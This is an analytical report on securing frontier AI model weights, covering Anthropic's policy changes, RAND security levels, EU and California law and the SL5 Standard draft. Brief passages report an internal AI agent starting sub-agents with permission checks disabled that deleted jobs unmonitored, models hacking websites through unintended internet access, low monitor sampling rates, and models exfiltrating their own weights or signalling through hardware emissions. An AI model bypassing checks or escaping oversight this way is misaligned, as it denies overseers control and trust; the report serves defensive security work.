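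Unusually, the SL4 recommendation also depends on who joins a credible, industry-wide safety regime. Anthropic would base the required security on the strongest plausible attacker outside that regime. Developers or states inside it would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights, so the recommended level of security could fall if a rival state joined. This assumes that members wouldn't steal from one another, which would be hard to verify because a victim of weight theft may never notice it.

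### What the February 2026 rewrite changed

Anthropic had committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. It dropped that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If a careful company paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

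This argument works better for pausing development than for protecting weights. A company that secures its weights makes them harder to steal even if no competitor does the same. But the argument still has some force, because the benefit to society is smaller if a thief can get a nearly equal model from a careless rival.

The new policy contains three commitments that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, one that crosses the threshold for automating AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
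- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety case, it will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay if necessary.
- If a single competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

Suppose one rival isolated its weights to SL4 standards and another kept them on ordinary cloud servers. The second commitment would not apply, because a single competitor with weak security rules it out. The third might apply, but an expensive overhaul of data centres could be much harder for Anthropic than for a rival that owned its buildings. Anthropic adds that it may pause in other circumstances and would strongly consider doing so.

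For future models, the rewrite also drops the lists of required controls that earlier versions attached to numbered safety levels. Anthropic now considers such lists too rigid and asks instead for a "strong argument" that attackers won't gain a significant ability to cause catastrophe. It concedes that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good argument, a problem that RAND had proposed fixed levels to avoid.

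Anthropic expects independent bodies to judge these arguments eventually, but its current policy requires little outside review. Roughly once a year, a third party reviews whether the company followed its main procedures. This reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published a report on time without finding out whether anyone could steal its weights. A full outside review of a risk report is mandatory only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and has redactions so significant that a reader couldn't assess its conclusions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request one.

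Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) sets public goals that the company doesn't treat as hard commitments. It lists the goal of "launching" ambitious research projects as completed in April, when the company had chosen two projects and begun work on them. This research won't make the weights harder to steal until it produces something the company can install.

### The attackers that ASL-3 leaves out

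Anthropic's ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 have similar names but are meant to protect against different attackers. SL3 covers disloyal employees, and Anthropic has narrowed ASL-3 to exclude some of them.

The critical post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* quotes the October 2024 version of the policy, which already excluded two kinds of outside attacker. One was any state-sponsored programme that specifically targets Anthropic, for example through new combinations of attacks or by compromising an insider. The other was a group of about ten non-state actors that had state-level resources and could build new attacks from zero-days. Anthropic reasoned that further testing should confirm that its model would not meaningfully increase these groups' ability to do harm.

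On 14 May 2025, Anthropic widened the exclusion from its ASL-3 standard to all sophisticated insiders, having explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" before. Later that month, it activated ASL-3 for the first time, with Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). When the standard took effect, it therefore did not cover the threat from a sophisticated employee acting alone.

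Anthropic gave two reasons. First, the weapons scenarios it had in mind involve large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and it thought a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably gets past a model's refusals, was more likely to cause that than theft. Anthropic also argued that few employees would be capable of stealing the model, so they added little to the risk. Second, the main danger it saw from models that can do AI research was that they might sabotage work inside the company, which doesn't require theft.

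The first reason is weaker than it looks. If just one employee posts the weights online, large numbers of people can use the model without safeguards. A developer can block a jailbreak once it discovers it but can't recall a leaked model, so comparing only the likelihood of jailbreaks and leaks ignores how long each would last. Theft is less likely because few employees are capable of it, but RAND's experts still regarded insiders as a significant source of risk.

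Anthropic has planned defences against insiders despite the exclusion from the standard. In October 2024, it set out non-binding plans for ASL-3 that included several clearance levels, research tools that give no direct access to weights, an insider threat programme and fake weights as decoys (Anthropic, 2026). Access would be temporary and would require a reason, a hardware device and another employee's approval. Outside testers would simulate theft by insiders. These measures might well stop a sophisticated engineer, but Anthropic doesn't promise that they will.

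It is harder to say whether ASL-3 covers attacks from cloud providers. The critical post argues that a developer's weights are at most as secure as the companies whose machines hold them. On its reading, Anthropic had committed to withstand corporate espionage teams, including any at those companies, and probably could not. The disagreement is partly about how to define ASL-3's terms. ASL-3 excludes sophisticated insiders, which could include some staff at Amazon or Google, but the post argues that "insiders" was never meant to include another company's employees. ASL-3 also excludes very sophisticated attackers, but several people consulted for the post thought it highly unlikely that this exclusion covers the cloud companies. "Corporate espionage" could mean spying by anyone from a small competitor to the company that runs the data center, and ASL-3 would be clearer if Anthropic specified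 which.

### Frameworks from four other developers

The frameworks that four other developers published in 2025 differ in how precisely they describe the attacker.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework uses RAND's security levels directly. It recommends security of about SL2 for models that could give significant help with biological attacks or hacking, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. SL2 doesn't include protection against insiders or well-resourced criminal groups. Google DeepMind therefore recommends less security than Anthropic planned for a model that could help amateurs make a biological weapon.

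In August 2025, xAI claimed its security was sufficient to prevent a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. That term could cover anyone from a lone hacker to a crime syndicate, but it excludes states. OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires stronger security once a model reaches a "High" level of ability in biology and chemistry, hacking, or improving AI. It describes types of control, such as access management and layered defences, but does not adopt RAND's levels.

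Under its February 2025 framework, Meta would limit access to a model with critical risks to a small number of experts. It would also protect the model against theft, but only as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. Meta could therefore reject a feasible control as too expensive.

These comparisons hold only for the dates given. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026, and the May 2025 change shows how much a revised footnote can matter. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi (2026) writes that he takes such documents seriously but no longer literally. He expects a developer to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act cautiously if a model seems dangerous without crossing one. That may lead to sensible decisions, but it means outsiders cannot rely on the text.

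### What the law requires

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Act's introductory text mentions leaks and theft, and suggests securing weights, algorithms and servers, but the Act doesn't specify how strong the security must be. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

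The EU's Code of Practice, which companies may sign to help show that they comply with the law, adds detail. A signatory sets a "security goal" that specifies which attackers its measures should stop. The goal must cover insiders, outside attackers who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects, and must reflect how capable the company's models are. The company then chooses measures suited to that goal.

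The Code sets a useful minimum because signatories can't exclude insiders altogether. They could probably still exclude the most sophisticated insiders, as Anthropic does, since the Code doesn't specify how skilled an insider they must be able to stop. A developer can also argue about which state attackers it "expects", so much depends on how the Commission interprets these terms.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the cybersecurity practices that protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law sets no minimum level of protection, but it makes a company's own promises enforceable, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This may give companies a reason to promise less.

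It can be unclear which promises the law enforces. Anthropic calls its scaling policy voluntary and says it addresses the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents, so missing a roadmap goal would not automatically break California law.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. Theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service quietly copied a model and used it for its own research, the theft might not count, although security specialists worry most about this kind of theft. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed legislation that would make any unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone was hurt. That would help fill the gaps in the public record, at least for thefts that the developer notices.

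Neither the EU Act nor SB 53 refers to RAND's levels. A developer could fall short of SL3 and still comply with both if the Commission considered its security "adequate" and that security was consistent with the developer's own published framework.

### Anthropic's risk report of August 2026

Since the rewrite, Anthropic has had to publish a risk report every three to six months that covers, among other things, its current protections. The second report, dated 14 August 2026, is 186 pages long and includes an appendix on weight security. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) summarizes it from a cybersecurity perspective and describes what Anthropic conceded.

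Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard is meant to stop cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It does not cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers with new chains of zero-days. Anthropic states that no frontier developer, including itself, currently meets the higher standard needed to stop those attackers.

The appendix lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for access to weights, hardware security keys, a list of permitted programs, separated networks, and central monitoring for unusual activity. Others restrict where in the cloud staff may store data and reject privileged operations from unapproved locations. Privileged cloud accounts must reauthenticate every hour, much longer than the 60 seconds RAND suggested for sensitive actions.

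Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten controls, and readers can't tell which six. The caveats could be minor, or they could exempt some research systems from two-person approval. Anthropic has good reason to hide such gaps from thieves, but as a result the public list overstates the controls by an unknown amount. Anthropic shares the full report with at least 200 employees, who can object if they think the public version is misleading. According to thezvi, the company's trust had the power to ask for an outside review of the August report but had not used it.

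Anthropic expects its model weights to become harder to protect, for three reasons. It is adding computing power from several providers whose security varies, which gives attackers more places to attack. Its models are improving faster than its defences, so the attackers who might want them are becoming more sophisticated. Stealing the weights also becomes relatively more attractive as Anthropic closes other ways of exploiting its models, for instance by checking customers more strictly and making distillation harder.

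The third reason is that stronger defences against distillation make it more important to defend against the attackers that ASL-3 excludes. A company that used to distil models through thousands of fake accounts may lack the skill to break into a weight store, so some copyists will probably give up, but a state with that skill may try to steal the weights instead.

The report describes an incident in which a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain a key that gave them access to Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026. The route had been open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview had been reachable for about two of them. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes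 of the tip, and nobody took any weights.

For weight security, the weeks before the tip matter more than the impressive 90 minutes. If a similar flaw had led to the weight store, an intruder copying at 10 megabits a second could have taken about three quarters of a two-terabyte model in two weeks. The contractors could use the models but never reached the files, so the incident doesn't show that the weight store was poorly monitored.

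In another case, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start more agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. According to ai.rud.is, no automated monitoring covered any of the agents, and staff found out because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks, but its monitoring still doesn't cover all use of sensitive clusters.

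An agent like that has much the same access as an employee, and it can do harm by mistake or because someone has manipulated it. In its plans for more capable models, Anthropic therefore counts AI systems among the insiders it wants to monitor. Its coverage so far is uneven, and for some internal traffic in which models use tools, monitors examine 0.2 percent. If the monitors pick exchanges at random, each suspicious one has a 1 in 500 chance of being examined, and there would have to be about 350 for an even chance that at least one was.

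thezvi doubts that Anthropic could reliably stop a future model from copying its own weights out of the company. He points to an evaluation in which Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, with three incidents of hacking real websites. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back through its records. That was a failure to isolate a test, and the weight store may be much better protected. It does count against assuming that the company would quickly notice something unexpected.

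### The ratings reported in December 2026

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below SL3. Daily Sabah, which carried Reuters' account, attributes the rating to two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report independently, and neither company immediately answered its request for comment.

Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security practices. She says the two are "not even fully at Rand SL-3", which she considers well below what is needed to stop a highly capable state such as China. She spoke on the record, which makes the rating more credible, but the coverage doesn't explain what evidence she saw.

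In its reply to the Financial Times, Anthropic pointed to significant investments in protecting its weights and called for continued cooperation between companies and governments, Gupta reports. OpenAI replied that the security of its models is a core priority and that it uses several layers of defence, as well as AI itself, according to the Cypriot newspaper Politis (*Ευάλωτα σε κρατικές κυβερνοεπιθέσεις τα συστήματα της OpenAI και της Anthropic*). Neither company disputed the rating in the replies as these outlets report them.

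The rating is hard to interpret without knowing who made it, when, and which systems they examined. It is also unclear whether "at SL3" refers to RAND's list of measures or to the attackers a company can stop. "Just below" could mean that the company lacks one minor measure or that an engineer could steal a model's weights. The phrase also describes two companies, which may not be equally secure.

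Some of the coverage added errors. The summary above Mehta's article, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts both companies "below the required Rand Corporation Level 3 standard", but the article itself puts them at or below Level 3. RAND doesn't require any level, and neither does EU or California law.

Anthropic's rating fits what the company had already published. ASL-3 covers roughly the same outside attackers as RAND's SL3 but excludes the sophisticated insiders that SL3 includes, so a company could fully meet ASL-3 and still be just below SL3. The August report had also acknowledged that Anthropic could not stop advanced state attackers. Anthropic's rating would therefore be plausible even without the anonymous sources.

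OpenAI's announcements list security measures rather than the attackers those measures would stop, so the Financial Times's sources matter more here. The newspaper reported in July 2025, citing people at the company, that OpenAI kept much of its technology on systems disconnected from the internet, checked fingerprints at the doors of some rooms, and allowed no connection to the internet without specific approval. Babel's *FT*, a Ukrainian summary of that report, explains that the last rule was meant to protect weights. It also describes a practice called "tenting", in which staff working on the o1 model had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in shared parts of the office.

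These measures resemble parts of RAND's higher levels, but they are consistent with a rating around SL3 because SL4 requires much more, including hardware limits on output.

The ratings came out two days after the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption. Gupta reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software able to break some encryption standards. US officials said the danger was neither immediate nor widespread. If a model helped make those discoveries, a state that stole it might be able to repeat them, so the same level of security now protects something more dangerous than it did a year or two earlier.

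### Should developers have to do more?

In its defence, Anthropic says it doesn't believe any leading developer can stop the most advanced state attackers, and it thinks protecting weights from them requires cooperation with governments. Its explanation of the February rewrite, mirrored as *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), cites RAND to support the need for government cooperation.

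The first claim is hard to check, because Anthropic can't see its competitors' defences in detail and they have good reason to hide them. It is probably true, given RAND's 2024 findings and the Financial Times's reporting on OpenAI. But a comparison with rivals doesn't show that a developer is secure. If all of them are at SL3, a capable state can probably steal from any of them. Anthropic seems to accept this in principle, since it promises in its policy to acknowledge significant risks from its models even when other developers' models add as much risk.

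The second claim is stronger. Intelligence agencies know which companies foreign states are targeting and how, and much of that is classified. A developer also can't vet its staff as thoroughly as a government can. Rosen, who is critical of the companies, agrees that they need classified threat assessments and specialised help. Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, a Greek account of the same report, attributes a similar view to the experts who spoke to the Financial Times.

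However, many of the missing measures don't depend on secret intelligence. Rosen lists isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and limiting employees' access, and RAND published detailed versions of all three in 2024. A developer can reduce the number of people who can copy its weights, or check whether two-person approval has exceptions, without a classified briefing. It does need government help for the last steps, such as judging whether a defence would stop a particular intelligence service.

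Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, went further, telling the newspaper that the companies were capable of doing much more about security and should be required to. A legal requirement on all of them would largely remove Anthropic's main reason for not promising SL4, which is that a company acting alone would fall behind its competitors because the necessary measures slow down research. Anthropic itself writes that its recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided which developers must make a case for their safety and whether that case is good enough.

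Developers in other countries might ignore a legal requirement to secure model weights, which is why Anthropic wants governments to harmonise their rules. A fixed list of controls could also go out of date, or push companies towards the measures that are easiest to document. A law could instead specify the kind of attacker developers must defend against and require independent testers to try regularly to steal the weights, but the testers would have to be skilled enough to imitate a state.

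Competition justifies less than the developers sometimes suggest. It explains why a company might hesitate to isolate all its research systems if its rivals don't. It doesn't explain why a company would exclude sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard covers, since protecting weights from its own staff also protects its investment from competitors. Nor does it justify withholding security test results from governments that have the clearance to see them.

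## How does an organisation move from one level to the next?

A developer that wants better security, or faces a legal requirement to improve it, needs a roadmap that sets out what it will build, in what order, by what dates, and who is responsible for each part. RAND's benchmarks describe what a company should have in place at the end. They are less useful for deciding what to do first, which matters because some of the measures take years.

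### What a roadmap can specify

A roadmap needs to name the attacker it is meant to stop, because a goal like "strengthen weight security" has no end point. If the goal is to stop a disloyal engineer by next June, the company can list the ways that engineer could steal the weights and check whether each piece of work blocks one.

RAND's general rule for ordering the work is to finish one level's measures before spending heavily on the next, but to start early on measures that take a long time. Some measures also depend on others. For example, an organisation has to remove stray copies of the weights before it caps outgoing data.

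To find out which measures will take longest, the company estimates each one's lead time, the time between deciding to do it and having it work. Changing a permission takes minutes, but a chip with new security features may take years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, writing about algorithmic insights, list buildings, staff vetting programmes and supplier checks as slow items. They advise any company that might eventually need the top levels to plan for these now, even if it won't finish them for years.

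Every roadmap item needs an owner who controls the money and people involved. A head of security can't be responsible for buying secure accelerators if another executive chooses the accelerators. Each item also needs evidence of completion that the company can't easily produce without doing the work. One of Anthropic's roadmap goals, "Launch a research project", is weak in this respect. Much stronger evidence would be that an outside team with an administrator's login failed to copy a test file from the weight store.

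A roadmap can include triggers, which are model abilities that require the company to start a piece of work or have a protection in place. It should specify what the company will do if a model reaches a trigger before the protection is ready, such as pausing training or running the model only on its best-protected machines.

When a company plans its roadmap, it cannot guarantee that the finished system will stop the attacker, or predict when a scientific discovery will happen. If a measure depends on unsolved research, the company can only set a date to review progress and choose a fallback in advance.

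### An illustrative plan from SL2 to SL4

Suppose a company at SL2 wants to reach SL4. The measures in the table come mostly from RAND's benchmarks, but the durations and owners are invented.

| Months | Work | Owner | Evidence of completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Find every copy of the weights and close remaining SL2 gaps | Head of security | An independent search finds no unlisted copy |
| 3–12 | SL3: copy-resistant interfaces, two-person approval, an insider threat programme, two independent layers | Head of research systems | Testers with an employee's login fail to take a dummy file |
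| 0–30 | Design and build isolated storage | Head of data centres | Inspectors find no unapproved connection |
| 0–36 | Specify, order and test accelerators with confidential computing | Head of hardware | Sample chips reject unsigned code and block the host's access to memory |
| 12–36 | Expand the security team to about 100 people | Chief executive | Trained staff cover every shift |
| 36–42 | Move the weights, delete old copies, switch on hardware output limits, test all four layers | Head of security | Each layer holds when testers assume that the others have failed |

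Most of the first year's effort goes into SL3, as RAND's rule suggests. Work on the accelerators and buildings also starts straight away because they determine the finishing date. If the company waited until it had finished SL3 before specifying its accelerators, it would reach SL4 in month 54 instead of month 42. But by starting early, the company risks ordering the wrong hardware, because it has not yet learned how its researchers can work without direct access to the weights.

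The 42 months also affect when the company should start. If it waits until tests show that a model needs SL4, it will have to leave that model underprotected or unused for three and a half years. It should instead start 42 months before it expects to have such a model, so if it expects one in 24 months, it should have started 18 months ago.

Forecasts of AI abilities are too uncertain to time a security upgrade precisely, so it makes sense for a company to do the slow work whatever its current models can do. It can leave quicker steps, such as moving the weights and tightening the output limit, until a model reaches the level of ability that triggers the upgrade.

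### The SL5 Standard

The *SL5 Standard*, which Thiergart and colleagues published as a preliminary draft in March 2026, applies this approach to the highest security level. It mainly covers what companies must plan years ahead, such as buildings, hardware and vetted staff.

The SL5 Task Force began in March 2025. In a talk that May, *Security*, Thiergart (2025) described an effort by about 40 people from across the industry to give US laboratories the option of deploying SL5 within three years. A year after its founding, the task force had about 100 people on its technical side. It now aims for companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to.

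Other descriptions of the project set shorter targets for activation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives three to six months, and the institute's staff profile *Lisa Thiergart* gives one to three months. Under any of these targets, a company could be fully prepared in 2029 without ever having operated at SL5.

The draft assumes an attack comparable to one by 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Over four years, that is at most $250,000 a year per person, which salaries and equipment could easily use up. The attackers also have state infrastructure and access that their agencies built over decades, so the budget understates their resources.

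The draft standard is mainly for a company close to fully automating its AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a company to gain more from using its best models internally than from selling access to them. The company decides which models are capable enough to be "covered" by the standard. The draft also treats an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the company's systems as a kind of insider. It relies on the defences against states to contain such a model and doesn't yet include measures specifically for it.

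The controls form an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls. Many controls in the catalogue contain blanks for each organisation to fill in, and the overlay fills in some of them and adds guidance. For example, NIST's control on entrance vestibules doesn't specify where to put them, while the overlay specifies every entrance and exit of the areas that house the protected network. A company that already uses the catalogue can see what it would have to add.

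The draft leaves some important numbers unspecified. NIST's control on preventing data theft calls for regular tests but lets the organisation choose how often, and Thiergart and colleagues don't set a frequency. They also don't give a figure for the limit on outgoing data, which they list as an open question. Two companies could therefore both follow the draft while one allowed a thousand times as much data out as the other.

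By June 2026 the standard had a web edition with 43 controls in 10 families. *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) shows that it was still version 0.1, last updated on 4 June. A company that implemented all 43 controls would still not reach SL5, because it would also need most of the controls in existing high-security baselines. The task force plans to map those controls in later versions.

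### How the design works

Suppose a researcher wants a covered model to design an experiment. She types her request at a terminal on the SL5 network, which is air-gapped (not connected to the internet or any other outside network). The request goes to a **weight enclave**, a smaller isolated network that contains the weights and the machines that need to read them. The model runs there on tested and signed code, and hardware limits how fast its answer can leave the enclave.

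If the model's answer includes experimental code, machines outside the enclave run it in a confined environment. Thiergart and colleagues separate experimental code from code that touches the weights because requiring the same approval for both would make research very slow. To use less of the limited bandwidth, the model could send out only a broad plan, which less capable models outside the enclave would carry out.

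Training, fine-tuning and interpretability research need direct access to the weights, so they have to happen inside an enclave. Each enclave must fit in a single building. A company may have several enclaves, but no network may connect them directly, and any transfer too large for the limit on outgoing data has to go on encrypted disks.

The buildings meet the standards for SCIFs, the sealed facilities where the US government handles its most sensitive intelligence. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes thick concrete walls, armed guards, and zones where staff cannot bring phones, USB drives or fitness trackers. It argues that a national AI project would probably need more security than most SCIFs provide.

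Thiergart and colleagues call the shielded areas Red Zones. Their walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous soundproofed barrier, with no windows unless a safety code requires them. Radio shielding and power conditioning keep attackers from learning from stray signals or changes in electricity use. The racks that run covered models have their own shielding, which weakens signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. One reason for this second layer is that an advanced model might be able to send hidden messages by varying its hardware's emissions.

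Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. Cables carrying enclave traffic out of a Red Zone also run through hardened, alarmed conduits. Ordinary SCIF rules require such conduits only for unencrypted traffic.

Staff obligations increase across five sensitivity levels. At the third, employees must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. At the fourth, they must also give notice of travel, and at the fifth, they face additional restrictions that continue after they leave the company.

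The draft's rules on people and rooms are hard to apply together. Only staff at the fifth level, which is for custodians of the weights, may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and at least two authorised people must be there at all times. But every terminal on the SL5 network has to be in a Red Zone, even in a remote office. A company with 300 researchers would have to make most of them custodians or have someone escort them at their desks all day.

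The SL5 Task Force's revised *Personnel Screening* control, in the web edition, calls for vetting people in proportion to their unescorted access to weight enclaves, which are a small part of the Red Zones. The problem would mostly disappear if the rule on entering rooms were also limited to those enclaves.

Fourteen of the 43 controls concern suppliers and purchasing. The company keeps an inventory of suppliers, applies its security requirements to their subcontractors, and inspects critical hardware, for example with X-rays. In the March draft, ten of these controls mainly refer readers to a separate NIST guide, so this part is much less specific than the part on accelerators.

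### Open questions and training across several sites

The draft leaves three main questions open: whether companies can vet staff well enough without government help, whether they can detect data designed to attack a model, and whether they can secure long-distance links against a state. All three affect distributed training, in which a company spreads one training run over several sites, for example because no single site has enough power.

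#### Links between sites

In ordinary distributed training, each site computes a correction for every weight, called a gradient, and the sites combine their gradients after every step. For a model with a trillion weights and 16-bit gradients, each site sends two terabytes per exchange. At one step every 10 seconds, each site would need to send 1.6 terabits a second. Under a limit of 100 kilobits a second, a single exchange would take about five years.

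Couriers could exchange gradients between sites once a day on encrypted disks, but each site would complete 8,640 steps between exchanges, and its copy of the model would drift away from the others. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at a task, may suit couriers better than other training because each site spends much of its time generating attempts. Thiergart and colleagues mention daily exchanges for this kind of training but call the idea speculative, and they accept that distributed training may prove infeasible under their rules.

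If encrypted links proved secure enough, the task force could relax the rule on disks. But a link fast enough to carry gradients is also fast enough for someone to steal the weights, so the company would need hardware that prevents anyone from redirecting the traffic to a machine outside an enclave.

#### Vetting staff

Each extra site needs more trusted people. Keeping one position filled around the clock takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours a week, or about five allowing for holidays. Two people must be present at all times, so each site needs about 10 custodians, and a training run over four sites needs about 40.

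The March draft relies on private vetting but warns that it may be inadequate. The revised control offers two routes. Government officials could investigate and clear staff under a formal partnership, which would give the strongest assurance but may require new laws. Companies could instead apply the task force's five-level framework themselves, though it would work much better with government information. If only the government route proves good enough, training would probably have to stay in countries whose governments were willing to take part.

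#### Screening data

An attacker who can't reach the weights might still plant documents that teach a model to misbehave when it sees a certain phrase. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want all outside data held in an isolated staging area until software has screened it. They say the best available detectors are inadequate against sophisticated attackers, and that a solution depends on research breakthroughs.

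People review only the data that the software flags or can't classify, and the company may check just a sample. Reviewers therefore don't see attacks that the software misses. The amount of data makes it hard to review more. RAND cited a rumour that GPT-4's training data exceeded 10 terabytes. If software flagged 0.1 percent of 10 terabytes of text, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 56 years of full-time work to read the flagged part.

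In distributed training, if one site trained on poisoned documents, its gradients would pass the effect to every other site, and those sites couldn't detect it by screening their own documents. A company could instead screen all data once at its best-equipped site, but any attack it missed would then reach every site directly.

### Hardware designed to hold weights

The task force's plans depend on accelerators that don't yet exist, so hardware research has to run alongside the building work. *AI Security Priorities*, the July 2026 agenda, ranks research areas using the views of more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society. Confidential computing ranked fourth in importance, a "tamper-proof secure weight module" eighth, and formal verification of security properties, such as a proof that a system can't leak its weights, ninth.

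A weight module would be a specialised device that protects weights against theft and physical tampering. In one possible design, the device would store the weights, run the model and return only the permitted answers. It would have no command for reading out the weights, and it would erase its encryption keys if someone opened it. Confidential computing instead adds protection to a general-purpose accelerator, so more can go wrong.

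A narrower device is also less useful. Training constantly rewrites the weights, and interpretability researchers need to inspect them, so the device would suit finished models. A model of several terabytes needs many chips, and the device would have to enclose all of them or encrypt the connections between them. If the company can update the device's software, an attacker may be able to change it too, but if nobody can update it, flaws can't be fixed.

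### What the measures cost

The air gap has the largest commercial cost. The public can't reach any system on the SL5 network, so a company can't use it to sell online access to a covered model. This matters less if Thiergart and colleagues are right that the best models will be worth more inside the company. If they are wrong, the company could lose most of a model's revenue or have to sell access to weaker models.

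Research inside the enclaves would also be slower. If an engineer makes 20 small changes to a program in a day and each takes 15 minutes to test and sign, she spends five hours waiting. Automation could shorten each wait, or engineers could make fewer, larger changes.

Extra security equipment can also make a system less reliable. If each of the two encryption devices on a link works 99.9 percent of the time and the link stops when either fails, it will be down for about 17.5 hours a year, compared with 8.8 hours with one device. The company could install a spare pair, but the task force hasn't yet decided how to design such backups.

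Thiergart and colleagues don't estimate the total financial cost. Much of the money would go on buildings and hardware, but the restrictions on staff may matter more in the long run, because talented researchers can work elsewhere and some won't accept windowless rooms, reports on their foreign contacts and restrictions on their next job.

The design limits these costs by applying the strictest rules only to covered models. Less dangerous models and most experiments can stay outside the enclaves. A company therefore has a strong incentive to define "covered" narrowly, and the draft lets it do so.

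### Would companies adopt SL5, and would it work?

Many people who work on weight security doubt that companies will make these sacrifices unless something forces them to. The talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, by a former member of Anthropic's security team, calls this the "incentive problem" but argues that it is solvable with work. A company that slows its research to protect its weights bears the full burden, while much of the benefit goes to the public. *Securing AI from exfiltration* says the companies' security teams are seeking stronger protection while trying not to slow development. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, without a change of course, companies will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5.

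Other sceptics, including some of RAND's experts, think that no measures would significantly hinder a top-priority state operation. A company has to use its weights, so they must be readable somewhere, and an attacker with years to prepare needs only one unforeseen gap in the rules. Air gaps help, but attackers have crossed them, and Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists digital access to air-gapped networks among the routes that defenders have to consider.

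This objection is a good argument against calling any system state-proof, but a weaker one against building SL5. If better security raises the cost of a theft from $10 million to $1 billion, even a rich state can attempt fewer thefts. If it delays the theft by two years, the stolen model may be out of date. The objection matters most if a company treats SL5 as permission to train a model whose theft would be catastrophic, because even a small chance of theft might then be too high.

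In an online exchange, jesse__ raised the different objection that protecting weights is an "unwinnable game" because attackers can always reach a model indirectly by using it. luiscosio, who used "we" when describing the project's prototypes, replied that some of the work no longer assumes unrestricted access, and that the team was trying out air-gapped or very low-bandwidth gateways to models. Such restrictions answer the objection for a model that only vetted staff use, but they don't help a company that wants millions of customers to use its best model, since some of those customers could still distil it.

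The task force's main answer to doubts about adoption is that companies can decide on SL5 later if they prepare enough now to have that choice. They need to prepare early because nobody can put up a shielded building or design a new chip at short notice.

Suppose preparation costs $200 million and lets a company reach SL5 in six months instead of three years. If the company thinks it has a 20 percent chance of needing SL5, preparing is worthwhile as long as reaching it 30 months sooner would be worth more than $1 billion. A developer whose most valuable model was at risk from a state might well value the time saved that highly.

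However, preparation shortens the time needed to reach SL5 without making research at SL5 any faster. A company that rejects SL5 today because its rivals would overtake it could still reject it for that reason in 2029, when the buildings are ready. That reason would be weaker if a rule requiring SL5 applied to its rivals too.

The option also loses value if nobody maintains it, because vetted staff leave and each new generation of accelerators needs the right security features. The six-month target is untested. *Lisa Thiergart*, a profile by the research training programme MATS, reports that Thiergart's team is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier AI companies. A company could use one for a drill, moving a dummy model into an enclave, having researchers work there under the full rules, and measuring how long the change takes and how much work the researchers still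 get done.

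## Who secures the weights when another organisation runs them under contract?

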